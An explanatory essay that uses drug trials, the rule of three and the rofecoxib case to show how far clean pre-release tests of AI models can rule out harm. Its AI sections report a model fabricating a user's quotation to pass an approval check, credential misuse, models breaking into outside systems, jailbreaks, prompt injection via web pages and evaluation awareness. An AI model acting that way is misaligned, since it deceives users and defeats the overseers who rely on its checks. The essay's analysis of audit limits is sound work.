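# What drug trials and drug safety monitoring can teach about judging AI models from tests before release

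## What do drug trials and AI audits check before release?

Drug companies test a new medicine on people before they sell it, and AI developers test a new model before they release it. Both run a limited number of tests under controlled conditions, and then far more people use the product under conditions that nobody controls. Since 1938, US law has required evidence that a drug is safe before it can be sold, and since 1962 it has also required evidence that the drug works, so researchers can compare decades of trial results with what the drugs later did. AI developers have published safety tests for only a few years. Their models are mostly large language models, which answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

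### A drug's path to the pharmacy

Drug developers first test a compound in cells and animals. They give animals rising doses, look for organ damage, and use the results to choose a first dose for humans. In the United States, they then apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to start human trials. The FDA reviews the trial plan but does not write it. Companies can ask the agency for advice at any stage, such as after phase 2, when they are planning their largest trials. They don't have to follow the advice, and the agency gives them wide latitude as long as the trial is thoughtfully designed and protects its participants.

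Human testing has three phases before approval. Achievable, a publisher of study guides, gives the usual sizes. Phase 1 takes 20 to 100 people and several months to find a dose that people can tolerate. Phase 2 takes up to several hundred patients who have the condition and lasts from a few months to two years. It gives investigators their first real evidence of whether the drug works, and they also record side effects. Many companies split this phase in two, and RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a professional textbook, describes the later part (phase 2b) as the search for the dose that keeps the benefit with the fewest side effects. Phase 3 tests the chosen dose in 300 to 3,000 participants. Most phase 3 trials randomly assign participants to receive the drug or to receive a placebo or an older treatment, so that the groups differ in little except the drug.

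Roughly 90% of drugs that enter human trials fail, according to IntuitionLabs, a company that publishes overviews of drug development. By Achievable's figures, about 70% of drugs pass phase 1 and only about 30% pass phase 2. But many drugs fail because they don't work well enough, so the high failure rate doesn't show how well trials catch harm.

### Why safety findings are a by-product

The number of people in a phase 3 trial usually comes from a calculation about benefit. Suppose 30% of patients recover on placebo and the company hopes that 40% will recover on the drug. By convention it wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if the difference is real, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

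n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 reflects the 5% significance level and the 0.84 reflects the 80% power. Everything else in the formula is a recovery rate, so no term refers to harm. A trial of a drug with a larger benefit also needs fewer patients, which leaves fewer people in whom a harm could appear.

Suppose the same drug causes liver failure in one patient in a thousand. Among 353 people taking it, the expected number of cases is about 0.35, and there is about a 70% chance that the investigators see none.

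Common harms are hard to attribute to a drug for a different reason, which is that they also happen to people who don't take it. Investigators record every *adverse event*, meaning any harmful occurrence in someone taking the drug, even a broken leg from a car crash. An *adverse reaction* is an adverse event that the drug caused or is suspected of causing. To tell whether the drug is causing a harm, investigators need the *background rate*, which is how often the harm occurs in comparable people who do not take the drug. The placebo group provides an estimate of this rate. If 1% of such patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway and the drug doubles that rate, investigators should expect three or four heart attacks in the placebo group and seven in the drug group, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

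Drug trials are occasionally made large enough to detect a rare harm. Merck enrolled around 70,000 infants in its trial of the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq because an earlier rotavirus vaccine had caused a rare bowel obstruction, and the company needed to show that its own did not. To plan a trial of that size, Merck had to know in advance which harm to look for.

### What approval means

After phase 3, the company submits its results and the regulator decides whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients and a particular use. An approved drug can still do harm. Regulators approve chemotherapy drugs that reliably make patients ill because the alternative is untreated cancer, but they would reject a headache pill with a small fraction of that toxicity.

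Regulators can also weigh only the known risks, which leave out any adverse reaction that is too rare for the trials to catch or takes longer to develop than the trials last. Monitoring therefore continues once the drug is on sale, in what IntuitionLabs and many others call phase 4. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) had been through all of the steps above, but its maker withdrew it in 2004, after five years on the market, because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke.

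### How developers audit an AI model

A *pre-release audit* tests an AI model for dangerous abilities or misaligned behaviour before the developer releases it. Misaligned behaviour is, roughly, behaviour that the developer did not intend and would not want, such as deceiving a user or sabotaging a task.

The developer runs most of the tests. The AI company Anthropic says this is true of its own models, and that outside evaluators contribute to its risk judgements and its decision to launch. The company makes the launch decision itself. OpenAI described a similar arrangement for its model GPT-6 Astra. It said that its own staff and outsiders tested the model for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards, and that an alignment evaluation could block even internal use of the model.

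Outside testers include METR, an independent research organisation, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data, for example. In one exercise, it tested seven models on two ranges, with 122 runs in total. Outside testers depend on the access and time they are given. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem, but AISI was unable to verify the final configuration, a situation in which a drug regulator could withhold approval.

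Auditors test a model's abilities and its tendencies, which need different methods. An ability test measures what the model could help a determined person do, such as make a biological weapon, break into a network or speed up AI research. For this, testers often use a version of the model without safety training, because refusals would hide the ability. A tendency test measures what the model does when it could misbehave, so testers want a model as close as possible to the one customers will get.

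### One system card

Developers publish the results in a *system card*, which the Norwegian research centre Simula describes as a technical report on how an AI system is developed, evaluated and deployed (*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated September 1 and runs to more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model, which Anthropic offers to everyone as Fable, with extra safeguards, and only to vetted customers as Mythos, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The card covered the latest version only until November 9, when Anthropic released the next one (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

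Anthropic assessed the risk from biological and chemical weapons with automated tests and with ratings by specialists who had tried to plan an attack with the model's help. The biologists' median rating of the model's usefulness was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that few experts in the world could provide. Anthropic concluded that the model may well be able to help someone with basic training make a *known* weapon, and applied safeguards for that reason. It also concluded that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to make a *novel* one. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the successor's card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the equivalent verdict but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed it. In a phase 3 trial, investigators normally fix the main measure and the test of success before they see any data.

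The main test of tendencies is an automated audit. One AI model, the investigator, is given a scenario and tries to get the model under test to behave badly. It can invent a user, write the instructions, supply fake tools or a real but isolated computer (a *sandbox*), and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Another model, the judge, then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, from flattery to attempts to escape the sandbox. Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions from about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. It used its earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and a variant of that model as the investigators and the judge.

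The scores are averages that depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Anthropic warns that they are hard to interpret in absolute terms and are useful mainly for comparing models. The main finding is that the new model behaved slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. This comparison is useful, but no one can convert it into a rate of harm.

Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model before release. In fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, the model worked around a restriction to finish its task. In one case, a check required the user's approval, and the model got past it by supplying a quotation the user had never written. The monitoring detected no *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance on a test), openly malicious action, or long-term strategic deception.

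### Three readings of a null result

A *null result* is the outcome of a test or trial that looked for a harm and did not find it. The sentence about sandbagging reports one. So does the statement that no patient in a trial of 1,000 developed liver failure, and that case shows how easily three different claims run together:

- We found no liver failure.
- Liver failure is rarer than about one case in 330 patients.
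- The drug does not cause liver failure.

"We found no harm" reports the result of a completed search. If the testers are honest, the statement is true, but its value as evidence depends on where they looked and how well. For example, the same system card reports that Anthropic screened the new model's training sessions for misuse of passwords and other credentials. It flagged no sessions in a fixed set of older training environments, but flagged 0.43% of sessions across the full set, which included newer environments. These flags covered attempts as well as completed misuse. Testers who had seen only the older environments would have correctly reported that they found no misuse.

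Even a large search can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which the company's models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic found three, then a fourth in a batch of transcripts it had overlooked. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. This null result is much stronger than one from the original search would have been, but it covers only the transcripts Anthropic searched and what its scan could recognise in them.

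"Harm is rarer than X" is a claim about cases that nobody has examined yet. Supporting it requires a number of cases, a level of confidence, and some reason to think that future cases will resemble the tested ones. When testing finds no harm, statisticians calculate X by dividing three by the number of cases, which is where the one in 330 comes from. It is harder to show that future cases will be similar. Anthropic tested whether hidden instructions on web pages could hijack Fable 5.1 while it operated a browser. With the strongest safeguards on, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded. But professional testers had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a criminal who works on Fable 5.1 directly will make a different kind of attempt. A model may also behave differently because it notices that it is being tested, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*.

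The figure of "fewer than 0.01%" is the share of outputs in which Anthropic's automated monitor detected the model getting round a restriction. It isn't quite a claim of this kind, because it leaves out any cases the monitor missed.

No finite number of clean tests can prove that there is no harm, and Anthropic does not claim there is none. When an AI reviewer of its draft card pointed to limited coverage of rare but serious behaviours, the company replied that no feasible number of test sessions could characterise the very rare ones. It called this "an inherent limitation of behavioral evaluations".

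Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the result of a search when its summary says the company has "not found evidence" of a jailbreak of critical severity. The card also makes a judgment about the world, rating the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports that rating by arguing that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four grounds: Anthropic's experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed the training adversarially, the particular way it trained these models, and the alignment assessment. Based on the assessment alone, Anthropic claims only that such misalignment is "unlikely".

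Those verdicts can also change. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by the break-ins. The company acknowledges that outside evaluators caught the break-ins, which its internal evaluations had missed.

Most readers of a system card will never see the transcripts, but they may still have to decide whether to give the model access to a company's email or a hospital's records. If the audit found no problems, which of the three claims can they draw from it? If the claim is "harm is rarer than X", what is X?

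## How much harm can a clean trial rule out?

Suppose 1,500 people take a new drug in trials and none of them develops liver failure. The true rate could still be above zero, but it can't be very high, because a drug that often caused liver failure would almost certainly have done so at least once among 1,500 people. Statisticians set an upper limit by finding the largest rate that could still plausibly produce no cases in a group that size.

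### Where the three comes from

Call the true rate p. Each patient has a probability p of liver failure and a probability 1 − p of escaping it. If the cases are independent, the probability that all n patients escape is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject a rate if it would produce a clean trial less than 5% of the time, so the largest rate they can't reject is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

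Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. For 1,500 patients it gives 1 in 500, and solving the equation exactly gives 1 in 501. The three comes from choosing 95% confidence. At 99.9% confidence it becomes about seven, because ln 0.001 is about −7, and the trial can rule out only rates above roughly 1 in 215.

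Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in a 1983 journal article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" By 1995, surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death or complication. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded them of the rule that year in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and recommended it for any series of more than 30 patients.

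A rate of 1 in 500 may sound low to one patient, but if a million people take the drug, it means 2,000 cases of liver failure. The clean trial can't exclude that. Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, which would still mean 100 cases per million users. The probability of seeing at least one case in the trial is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,500 ≈ 0.14

If seven companies each tested a drug with this defect on 1,500 people, about six would see no liver failure.

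The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, take an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a certain contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. It causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 people. They try a new agent on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known rate for the old agent, but few radiologists would think the new one is likely to be that bad.

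Winkler and colleagues prefer to start from what people already believe. Suppose that before the trial a radiologist expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and is 95% sure that its rate of harm is below 0.75%. After a clean trial of 167 patients, Bayes' rule (a formula for updating a probability on new evidence) lowers the expected rate to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%.

They also show that the upper limit isn't always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their best estimate of that rate. A doctor who relied on the upper limit would have underestimated her risk by a factor of about three.

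The criticism is fair, but when no events have occurred, the Bayesian answer depends heavily on the starting belief, as Winkler and colleagues themselves stress. With a new kind of drug, there may be little to base that belief on, and the company and the regulator may disagree about it, but both can calculate 3/n from the trial alone.

### What the 1,500 patients have to be like

The limit of 1 in 500 holds only if the patients are independent cases, if they resemble the people who will later take the drug, if investigators notice every case of the harm, and if they follow the patients for long enough. (An AI auditor who quotes 3/n needs similar conditions.)

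Cases are not independent when the same person is counted more than once. Suppose the 1,500 cases are courses of treatment, five each for 300 people. If liver failure depends mostly on a patient's constitution, someone who tolerated the first course will probably tolerate the next four. The trial then provides about as much evidence as 300 patients treated once, and the limit is closer to 1 in 100.

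The FDA uses the rule of three in its guidance *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), but only for patients who are "well observed". Investigators can monitor the liver with regular blood tests, but other harms are easier to miss. For example, many antidepressants affect sexual function, and patients don't readily bring this up. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), the FDA warns that routine monitoring can underestimate such effects or miss them entirely, and recommends asking about them directly with questionnaires. If investigators notice only half the cases of some harm, a clean trial of 1,500 patients is only as informative as one of 750 well-observed patients, and the limit doubles from 1 in 500 to 1 in 250.

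The length of follow-up matters just as much, because a patient who took the drug for a week can't show what it does over a year. Trial programmes usually have far fewer long-term patients than the total number they report.

### How many people take a drug before approval

In the 1990s, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a drug before approval. Their guideline is called ICH E1, after the International Conference on Harmonisation, and the European Medicines Agency published it as *Population Exposure* (1995). It covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. The rule of three shows what a clean result would mean at each length of treatment:

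| Length of treatment | People | Highest rate a clean result leaves open | Cases per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including short | about 1,500 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| Six months | 300 to 600 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 | 5,000 to 10,000 |
| One year | 100 | about 1 in 33 | 30,000 |

The bottom row reflects the regulators' reasoning that if 100 patients go a year without a serious adverse event, there is reasonable assurance that the yearly incidence is no higher than 3%. They thought 100 patients were enough because most adverse drug events first appear within the first few months, though they called the information on timing incomplete.

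The guideline expects companies to get a good picture of events that affect about 1% of patients within three months. It does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000. It calls for larger trials in some cases, such as when animal studies or related drugs point to a late harm, or when the drug's benefit is small.

Companies mostly meet this standard. In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (2013), Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues counted the people who had received at least one dose of each of 200 medicines approved in the European Union between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for standard drugs and 438 for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. A clean result in 438 people can't rule out a harm rate as high as about 1 in 146.

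Drugs for long-term use had been tested in more people, with a median of 2,338. About 80% of these drugs met the guideline's requirement of 100 people treated for a year, but for 58% of them, fewer than 1,000 people had taken the drug for that long. Trials hadn't grown much over the decades. An earlier count of successful British applications from 1987 to 1989 found a median of 1,480 people.

Duijnhoven and colleagues found no significant link between the number of people in a drug's trials and whether the drug was later withdrawn or suspended. By late 2011, regulators or companies had withdrawn or suspended six of the 200 medicines. Those six had a median of 2,161 people in their trials, against 1,694 for the drugs still on sale (p = 0.61). With only six such drugs, the study could have missed quite a large effect of trial size. Withdrawn drugs may also tend to have had bigger trials, because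 a drug for a common long-term illness usually has both large trials and many users in whom a rare harm can be discovered.

Moderately bigger trials would still miss the rarest serious harms. According to the FDA, most of the drugs withdrawn for liver damage caused death or a liver transplant in no more than 1 in 10,000 patients. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 patients without a case. Duijnhoven and colleagues suggest that 1,000 to 1,500 people should take a long-term drug for an extended period before approval, instead of the current few hundred. They don't ask for trials of 30,000, which would be expensive and would delay new drugs.

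The antibiotic trovafloxacin (Trovan) had much larger trials than most drugs. About 7,000 people took it before approval and none had liver failure, which puts the upper limit on its rate at about 1 in 2,300. The drug went on sale in the United States in February 1998. By June 1999 doctors had written about 2.5 million prescriptions, and the FDA (1999) had strongly linked the drug to acute liver failure in 14 patients, six of whom died.

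That is one known case per 180,000 prescriptions. At that rate, a group of 7,000 patients had about a 4% chance of including a case. The true rate was probably higher, since doctors don't report every case and some patients had several prescriptions. But even at ten times the rate, the trials would have found no cases about two times in three, so their accurate result was also consistent with what happened afterwards.

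### Looking for a milder form of the harm

The FDA can learn more about a drug's risk to the liver from a few thousand patients than 3/n suggests. Injured liver cells leak enzymes into the blood. If the injury is bad enough, the liver also stops clearing bilirubin, the yellow pigment that causes jaundice. A patient who shows both signs, with no other explanation such as hepatitis or a blocked bile duct, is called a Hy's Law case, after the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman. About one in ten of these patients dies or needs a transplant.

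If investigators see no Hy's Law cases in 3,000 patients, they can use the rule of three to put the rate of such cases below 1 in 1,000. The rate of fatal or transplant-level liver injury should then be below about 1 in 10,000. If they counted only those severe injuries, they would need 30,000 patients to reach the same conclusion.

Reviewers also use the sign to stop drugs. In trials of dilevalol, a blood-pressure drug, investigators saw two Hy's Law cases among about 1,000 people. Nobody had died, but the FDA did not approve the drug. A study in Portugal, where it was on sale, later found fatal liver injury.

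The method can miss harm even in the liver. The FDA notes that drugs that damage the cell's energy supply may not produce the early signs, and that short courses of treatment, as with many antibiotics, may not produce a visible excess of raised enzymes. The method also requires doctors to know what the early stage looks like and roughly how often it turns fatal, and they know neither of these for a harm that nobody has seen before.

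### When the harm is already common

Severe liver injury is so rare in people who aren't taking a harmful drug that investigators can treat a single unexplained case as a warning, even without a control group. Heart attacks are common enough in middle-aged patients with diabetes that a single case is almost no evidence against a drug, so investigators need a control group and far more patients to detect an increase.

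In 2007 Nissen and Wolski pooled 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone (Avandia), with 27,847 people in total, and found an odds ratio for heart attack of 1.43. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in the drug group by the odds in the control group. When the event is uncommon, it is nearly the same as the ratio of the two rates, so 1.43 means about 43% more heart attacks. In the control groups, about 36 people in 10,000 had a heart attack. If the drug really has this effect, about 51 in 10,000 users would have one.

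With 1,500 people in each group, investigators should expect between seven and eight heart attacks on the drug and between five and six on the comparison treatment, which is far too small a difference to tell from chance. To find out how many patients would be enough, we can put the two rates into the formula that gave 353 patients per group for the recovery rates:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0036 × 0.9964 + 0.00514 × 0.99486) / (0.00514 − 0.0036)² ≈ 29,000

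Duijnhoven and colleagues estimate that a trial needs approximately 30,000 people in each group, or 60,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The extra heart attacks come to about 15 in 10,000 users, or 1 in 650. If a drug caused liver failure at that rate, about 2,000 patients would be enough for a 95% chance of seeing a case. Either drug would harm about 1,500 people per million users, but detecting the extra heart attacks takes thirty times as many patients.

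A trial needs far more people to detect a small increase in risk than a large one. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that, for an illness with a background rate of 1 in 1,000, detecting a tenfold increase takes about 1,100 people per group, while detecting a doubling takes about 23,500. The increase in risk from rofecoxib was closer to a doubling.

Pooling many small trials is cheaper than running a huge one, but the result is less reliable. The 95% confidence interval around Nissen and Wolski's 1.43 ran from 1.03 to 1.98, so it barely excluded 1, which would mean no effect. None of the trials they pooled had been designed to study heart disease. *Thiazolidinediones and Cardiovascular Risk*, a review of rosiglitazone and a related drug, reports that the result was no longer statistically significant when other researchers reanalysed the data with different corrections.

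Part of the trouble is that many of the trials had hardly any events. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later collection of 54 rosiglitazone trials. In 15 of them nobody had a major cardiovascular event, and in another 21 all the events were in one group. The ratio of event rates between groups can't be calculated for those 15 trials and is zero or infinite for the other 21, so the pooled result depends on how the statistician handles these trials.

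European regulators had asked for a dedicated long-term trial, called RECORD, as early as 2000, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, another review of these drugs. The trial's 2009 results showed no increase in heart attacks compared with standard diabetes drugs. The FDA restricted rosiglitazone around that time, then relaxed the restrictions in 2013 because of RECORD, as the American College of Cardiology reported in *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013).

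*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) analyzed individual patient records, which were available for 33 trials. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's summary, the drug raised cardiovascular risk, especially the risk of heart failure. Heart attacks were also more common across the analyses, but the strength of that evidence varied, and the effect shrank when the researchers added trials for which they had only summary figures. Thirteen years after the first pooled analysis, researchers still couldn't say with confidence whether rosiglitazone raises the risk of a heart attack, or by how much.

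### What more patients of the same kind would not show

In every case so far, a large enough trial would in principle have found the harm. But some harms occur only in circumstances that the trial leaves out. A larger trial then lowers the upper limit, but the people at risk face the same danger as before.

One such circumstance is taking another medicine at the same time. Companies test the most likely combinations, but they can't test them all, since 1,000 medicines make almost 500,000 pairs. Roche withdrew its blood-pressure drug mibefradil (Posicor) in June 1998 because it slowed the breakdown of many other medicines, which could then build up to harmful levels. A trial that excluded people taking those medicines could have missed the danger even with 100,000 patients.

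Trials can also leave out whole groups of people. The FDA says investigators sometimes exclude the elderly, especially the very old, and patients with other diseases. The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Its maker withdrew it there in 1961 after doctors connected it with severe limb defects in babies whose mothers had taken it early in pregnancy. A trial without pregnant women could not have revealed this harm, however many people it enrolled.

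Other harms take longer to develop than the trial lasts. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen (Oraflex) impaired the flow of bile within the liver, which over many months caused serious and sometimes fatal injury, especially in elderly patients. Companies withdrew it in 1982. A three-month trial might have ended before the damage became serious, even with 50,000 patients. The 100 patients whom ICH E1 requires for a full year would have been more useful, but only if the injury was common enough to show up among 100 people and enough of them were elderly.

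Finally, patients and doctors don't always follow a drug's label. The painkiller bromfenac (Duract) was meant to be taken for at most ten days. In its first year on the US market, it caused a dozen cases of serious liver failure. Four of the patients died and eight needed transplants, and all twelve had taken the drug for more than ten days, according to Relias Media's *NSAID and CCB both withdrawn within days*. Investigators who kept every patient to the ten-day limit might have seen no liver failure, however many people they enrolled. But the FDA counts bromfenac among the drugs whose trials had shown signs of liver injury before the severe cases appeared.

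## Why did rofecoxib stay on sale for five years?

Before the FDA approved rofecoxib in May 1999, its maker, Merck, had tested it on 3,629 people in 58 studies, about 750 of them for more than a year. The ICH E1 guideline recommends only 1,500 people, 100 of them for a year. Ten months after approval, Merck learned that patients taking rofecoxib in a much larger trial had suffered several times as many heart attacks as those taking an older painkiller, but it kept selling the drug for another four and a half years.

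### Two reasons to watch the heart

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 also leaves the stomach lining less protected. By one common estimate, the resulting ulcers and bleeding killed 16,500 Americans a year. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1. It relieved pain no better than the older drugs, so the main argument for using it was that it was safer for the stomach.

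The same chemistry gave two reasons to worry about the heart. Platelets, the blood cells that start a clot, need COX-1 to clump together, and aspirin prevents heart attacks by disabling it. Other older painkillers might give a little of the same protection, which patients on rofecoxib would lack. Merck's scientists discussed this possibility in November 1996. By April 1998 they also knew that drugs of this type reduce the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that stops platelets from clumping, so rofecoxib might itself cause heart attacks. The epidemiologist Bruce Psaty gave both dates in his testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, published in *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004).

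Investigators have to compare rofecoxib with no treatment to tell the two possibilities apart. Merck's early trials included such a comparison, but it was small and short. In studies lasting six weeks, 1 of 412 people on placebo (0.24%) and 12 of 1,631 on rofecoxib (0.74%) had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. If the drug made no difference, the placebo group would still have one event or none more than a fifth of the time by chance. Confirming a threefold difference at these rates would take more than 3,000 people in each group. The FDA's medical reviewer, Lourdes Villalba, noticed the difference before approval and wrote that settling the question would take a larger database.

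Merck got a more reassuring result by comparing rofecoxib with other painkillers. Its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) reports a relative risk of 0.92 (the rate on rofecoxib divided by the rate on the other drugs) for heart attacks, strokes and other clot-related events, from eight trials with about 5,400 patients. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.50 to 1.67, so the true risk could have been anything from half that of the other drugs to two-thirds higher. Sandra Kweder of the FDA told senators in 2004 that the original data "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke". Her statement fairly described a null result, but that result was weak evidence of safety.

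### Twenty heart attacks against four

Merck had started a larger trial, called VIGOR, in January 1999 to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to one of the two drugs and followed them for a median of nine months. The rofecoxib group took 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose approved for long-term use, while the naproxen group took an ordinary dose.

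VIGOR had no placebo group because, according to Kweder, patients with rheumatoid arthritis would have had to go without pain relief and would have dropped out. The investigators also excluded anyone who needed aspirin, because aspirin causes stomach bleeding and would have made the main result harder to interpret. Both decisions made sense in a study of the stomach. Independent committees checked each suspected heart attack or stroke, but only so that Merck could later pool these events with those from other trials. The plan for VIGOR did not include a separate analysis of them.

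Rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen, as Merck had hoped. Ulcers, bleeding and similar events affected 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. If the two drugs carried the same risk, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 650 trials. When strokes and other clots were included, the count was 45 patients on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen.

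Detecting a modest rise in a common harm can take tens of thousands of patients, as with rosiglitazone, but detecting a fivefold difference takes far fewer. Psaty calculated that if 1,000 patients took rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year, they would have about 24 fewer stomach events, including eight fewer severe ones, and six more heart attacks. About a quarter of heart attacks are fatal, while most patients recover fully from the stomach events.

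### Did naproxen protect the heart?

Merck accepted the difference but explained it by saying that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. VIGOR could not refute this directly, because without a placebo group it gives only a ratio:

rofecoxib's risk ÷ naproxen's risk = 5

The risk of a heart attack was five times as high on rofecoxib as on naproxen. If rofecoxib was harmless, naproxen would have to prevent 80% of heart attacks to explain that difference. Merck's own scientists had estimated that aspirin prevents 25 to 30%. If naproxen worked as well as aspirin and prevented about 25%, the risk on rofecoxib would be about 3.75 times the risk on no treatment.

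Chance could account for part of these differences. The 95% confidence interval for the fivefold ratio ran from 1.68 to about 20, and at the lower end naproxen would need to prevent only 40% of heart attacks to explain the result. For the wider count of clots, the ratio was 2.38, with an interval from 1.39 to 4.00. At the lower end of that interval, naproxen would need to prevent 28% of clots, which is about what aspirin achieves. The naproxen explanation was therefore possible, but only if naproxen worked as well as aspirin and chance had exaggerated the difference.

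Merck had evidence for the first of these conditions. In laboratory tests, naproxen at the VIGOR dose kept platelet clumping almost completely suppressed between doses, while ibuprofen's effect wore off and diclofenac's was weaker. Naproxen also lengthened bleeding time by about 79%, within the range reported for aspirin. Flurbiprofen, another painkiller that acts strongly on platelets, cut heart attacks by 71% compared with placebo in a trial of 464 heart patients.

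Its best evidence came from two unfinished, placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib in elderly people with early Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. By September 2000, the relative risk of clot-related events was 0.85, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.35. That result makes a fourfold increase in heart attack risk seem unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an increase of a third. The patients also took only 25 mg a day, half the VIGOR dose.

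But Shari Targum, the FDA's cardiovascular reviewer, pointed out that nobody had tested naproxen against placebo for preventing heart attacks. The agency's reviewers also saw a trend towards more cardiovascular events on rofecoxib in two smaller trials. Naproxen could not explain that trend, because these trials had compared rofecoxib with placebo and with nabumetone, another painkiller. Janet Woodcock of the FDA later told PBS there had been "very little evidence" that naproxen had a protective effect.

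A large trial of rofecoxib against placebo, with heart attacks and strokes as the main outcome, would have shown whether the drug caused them. Doctors could not ethically leave arthritis patients without pain relief for years, but Merck was already testing the drug in people who did not need a painkiller. According to Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who also testified to the senators, plans for a 30,000-patient study became public in 2001, but the study never started. A press report he cited described a slide prepared for Merck executives, and the slide said there was "no compelling marketing need for such a study".

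Merck says it chose a different design, which would combine three placebo-controlled trials with a total of more than 25,000 people at risk of colon polyps, bowel cancer or prostate cancer. The plan was reasonable, but Merck didn't finalise the protocol until October 2002, two and a half years after the first VIGOR results.

### Two years to change a label

The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and presented them to a committee of outside advisers in February 2001. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the committee, thought naproxen had probably protected the heart "at least in part", and noted that the heart attack rate on naproxen resembled the rate among aspirin users in another study. The acting chair warned that this comparison was weaker than the other evidence the committee had. *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* (Berman, 2021) criticizes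 the committee for not pressing for further studies, and reports that seven of its ten invited experts had declared interests in companies whose drugs they were judging.

Merck, meanwhile, was telling doctors that rofecoxib had a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile". In September 2001 the FDA sent the company a warning letter that called this claim "simply incomprehensible" in light of VIGOR. But the drug's label did not mention the heart attacks until April 2002, and it listed them under "Precautions", a less prominent heading than "Warnings". The FDA had to negotiate the wording of a label with the company until 2007, when Congress gave it the power to order safety changes. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, told the senators that the new label did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

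### Three missing heart attacks

Doctors who read about VIGOR in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 learned less than the FDA knew. Bombardier and colleagues reported heart attacks only as rounded percentages (0.4% on rofecoxib and 0.1% on naproxen), without the number of cases. They gave the stomach results as the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, reporting a lower risk on naproxen (relative risk 0.2). Berman argues that this reversal hid the size of the problem.

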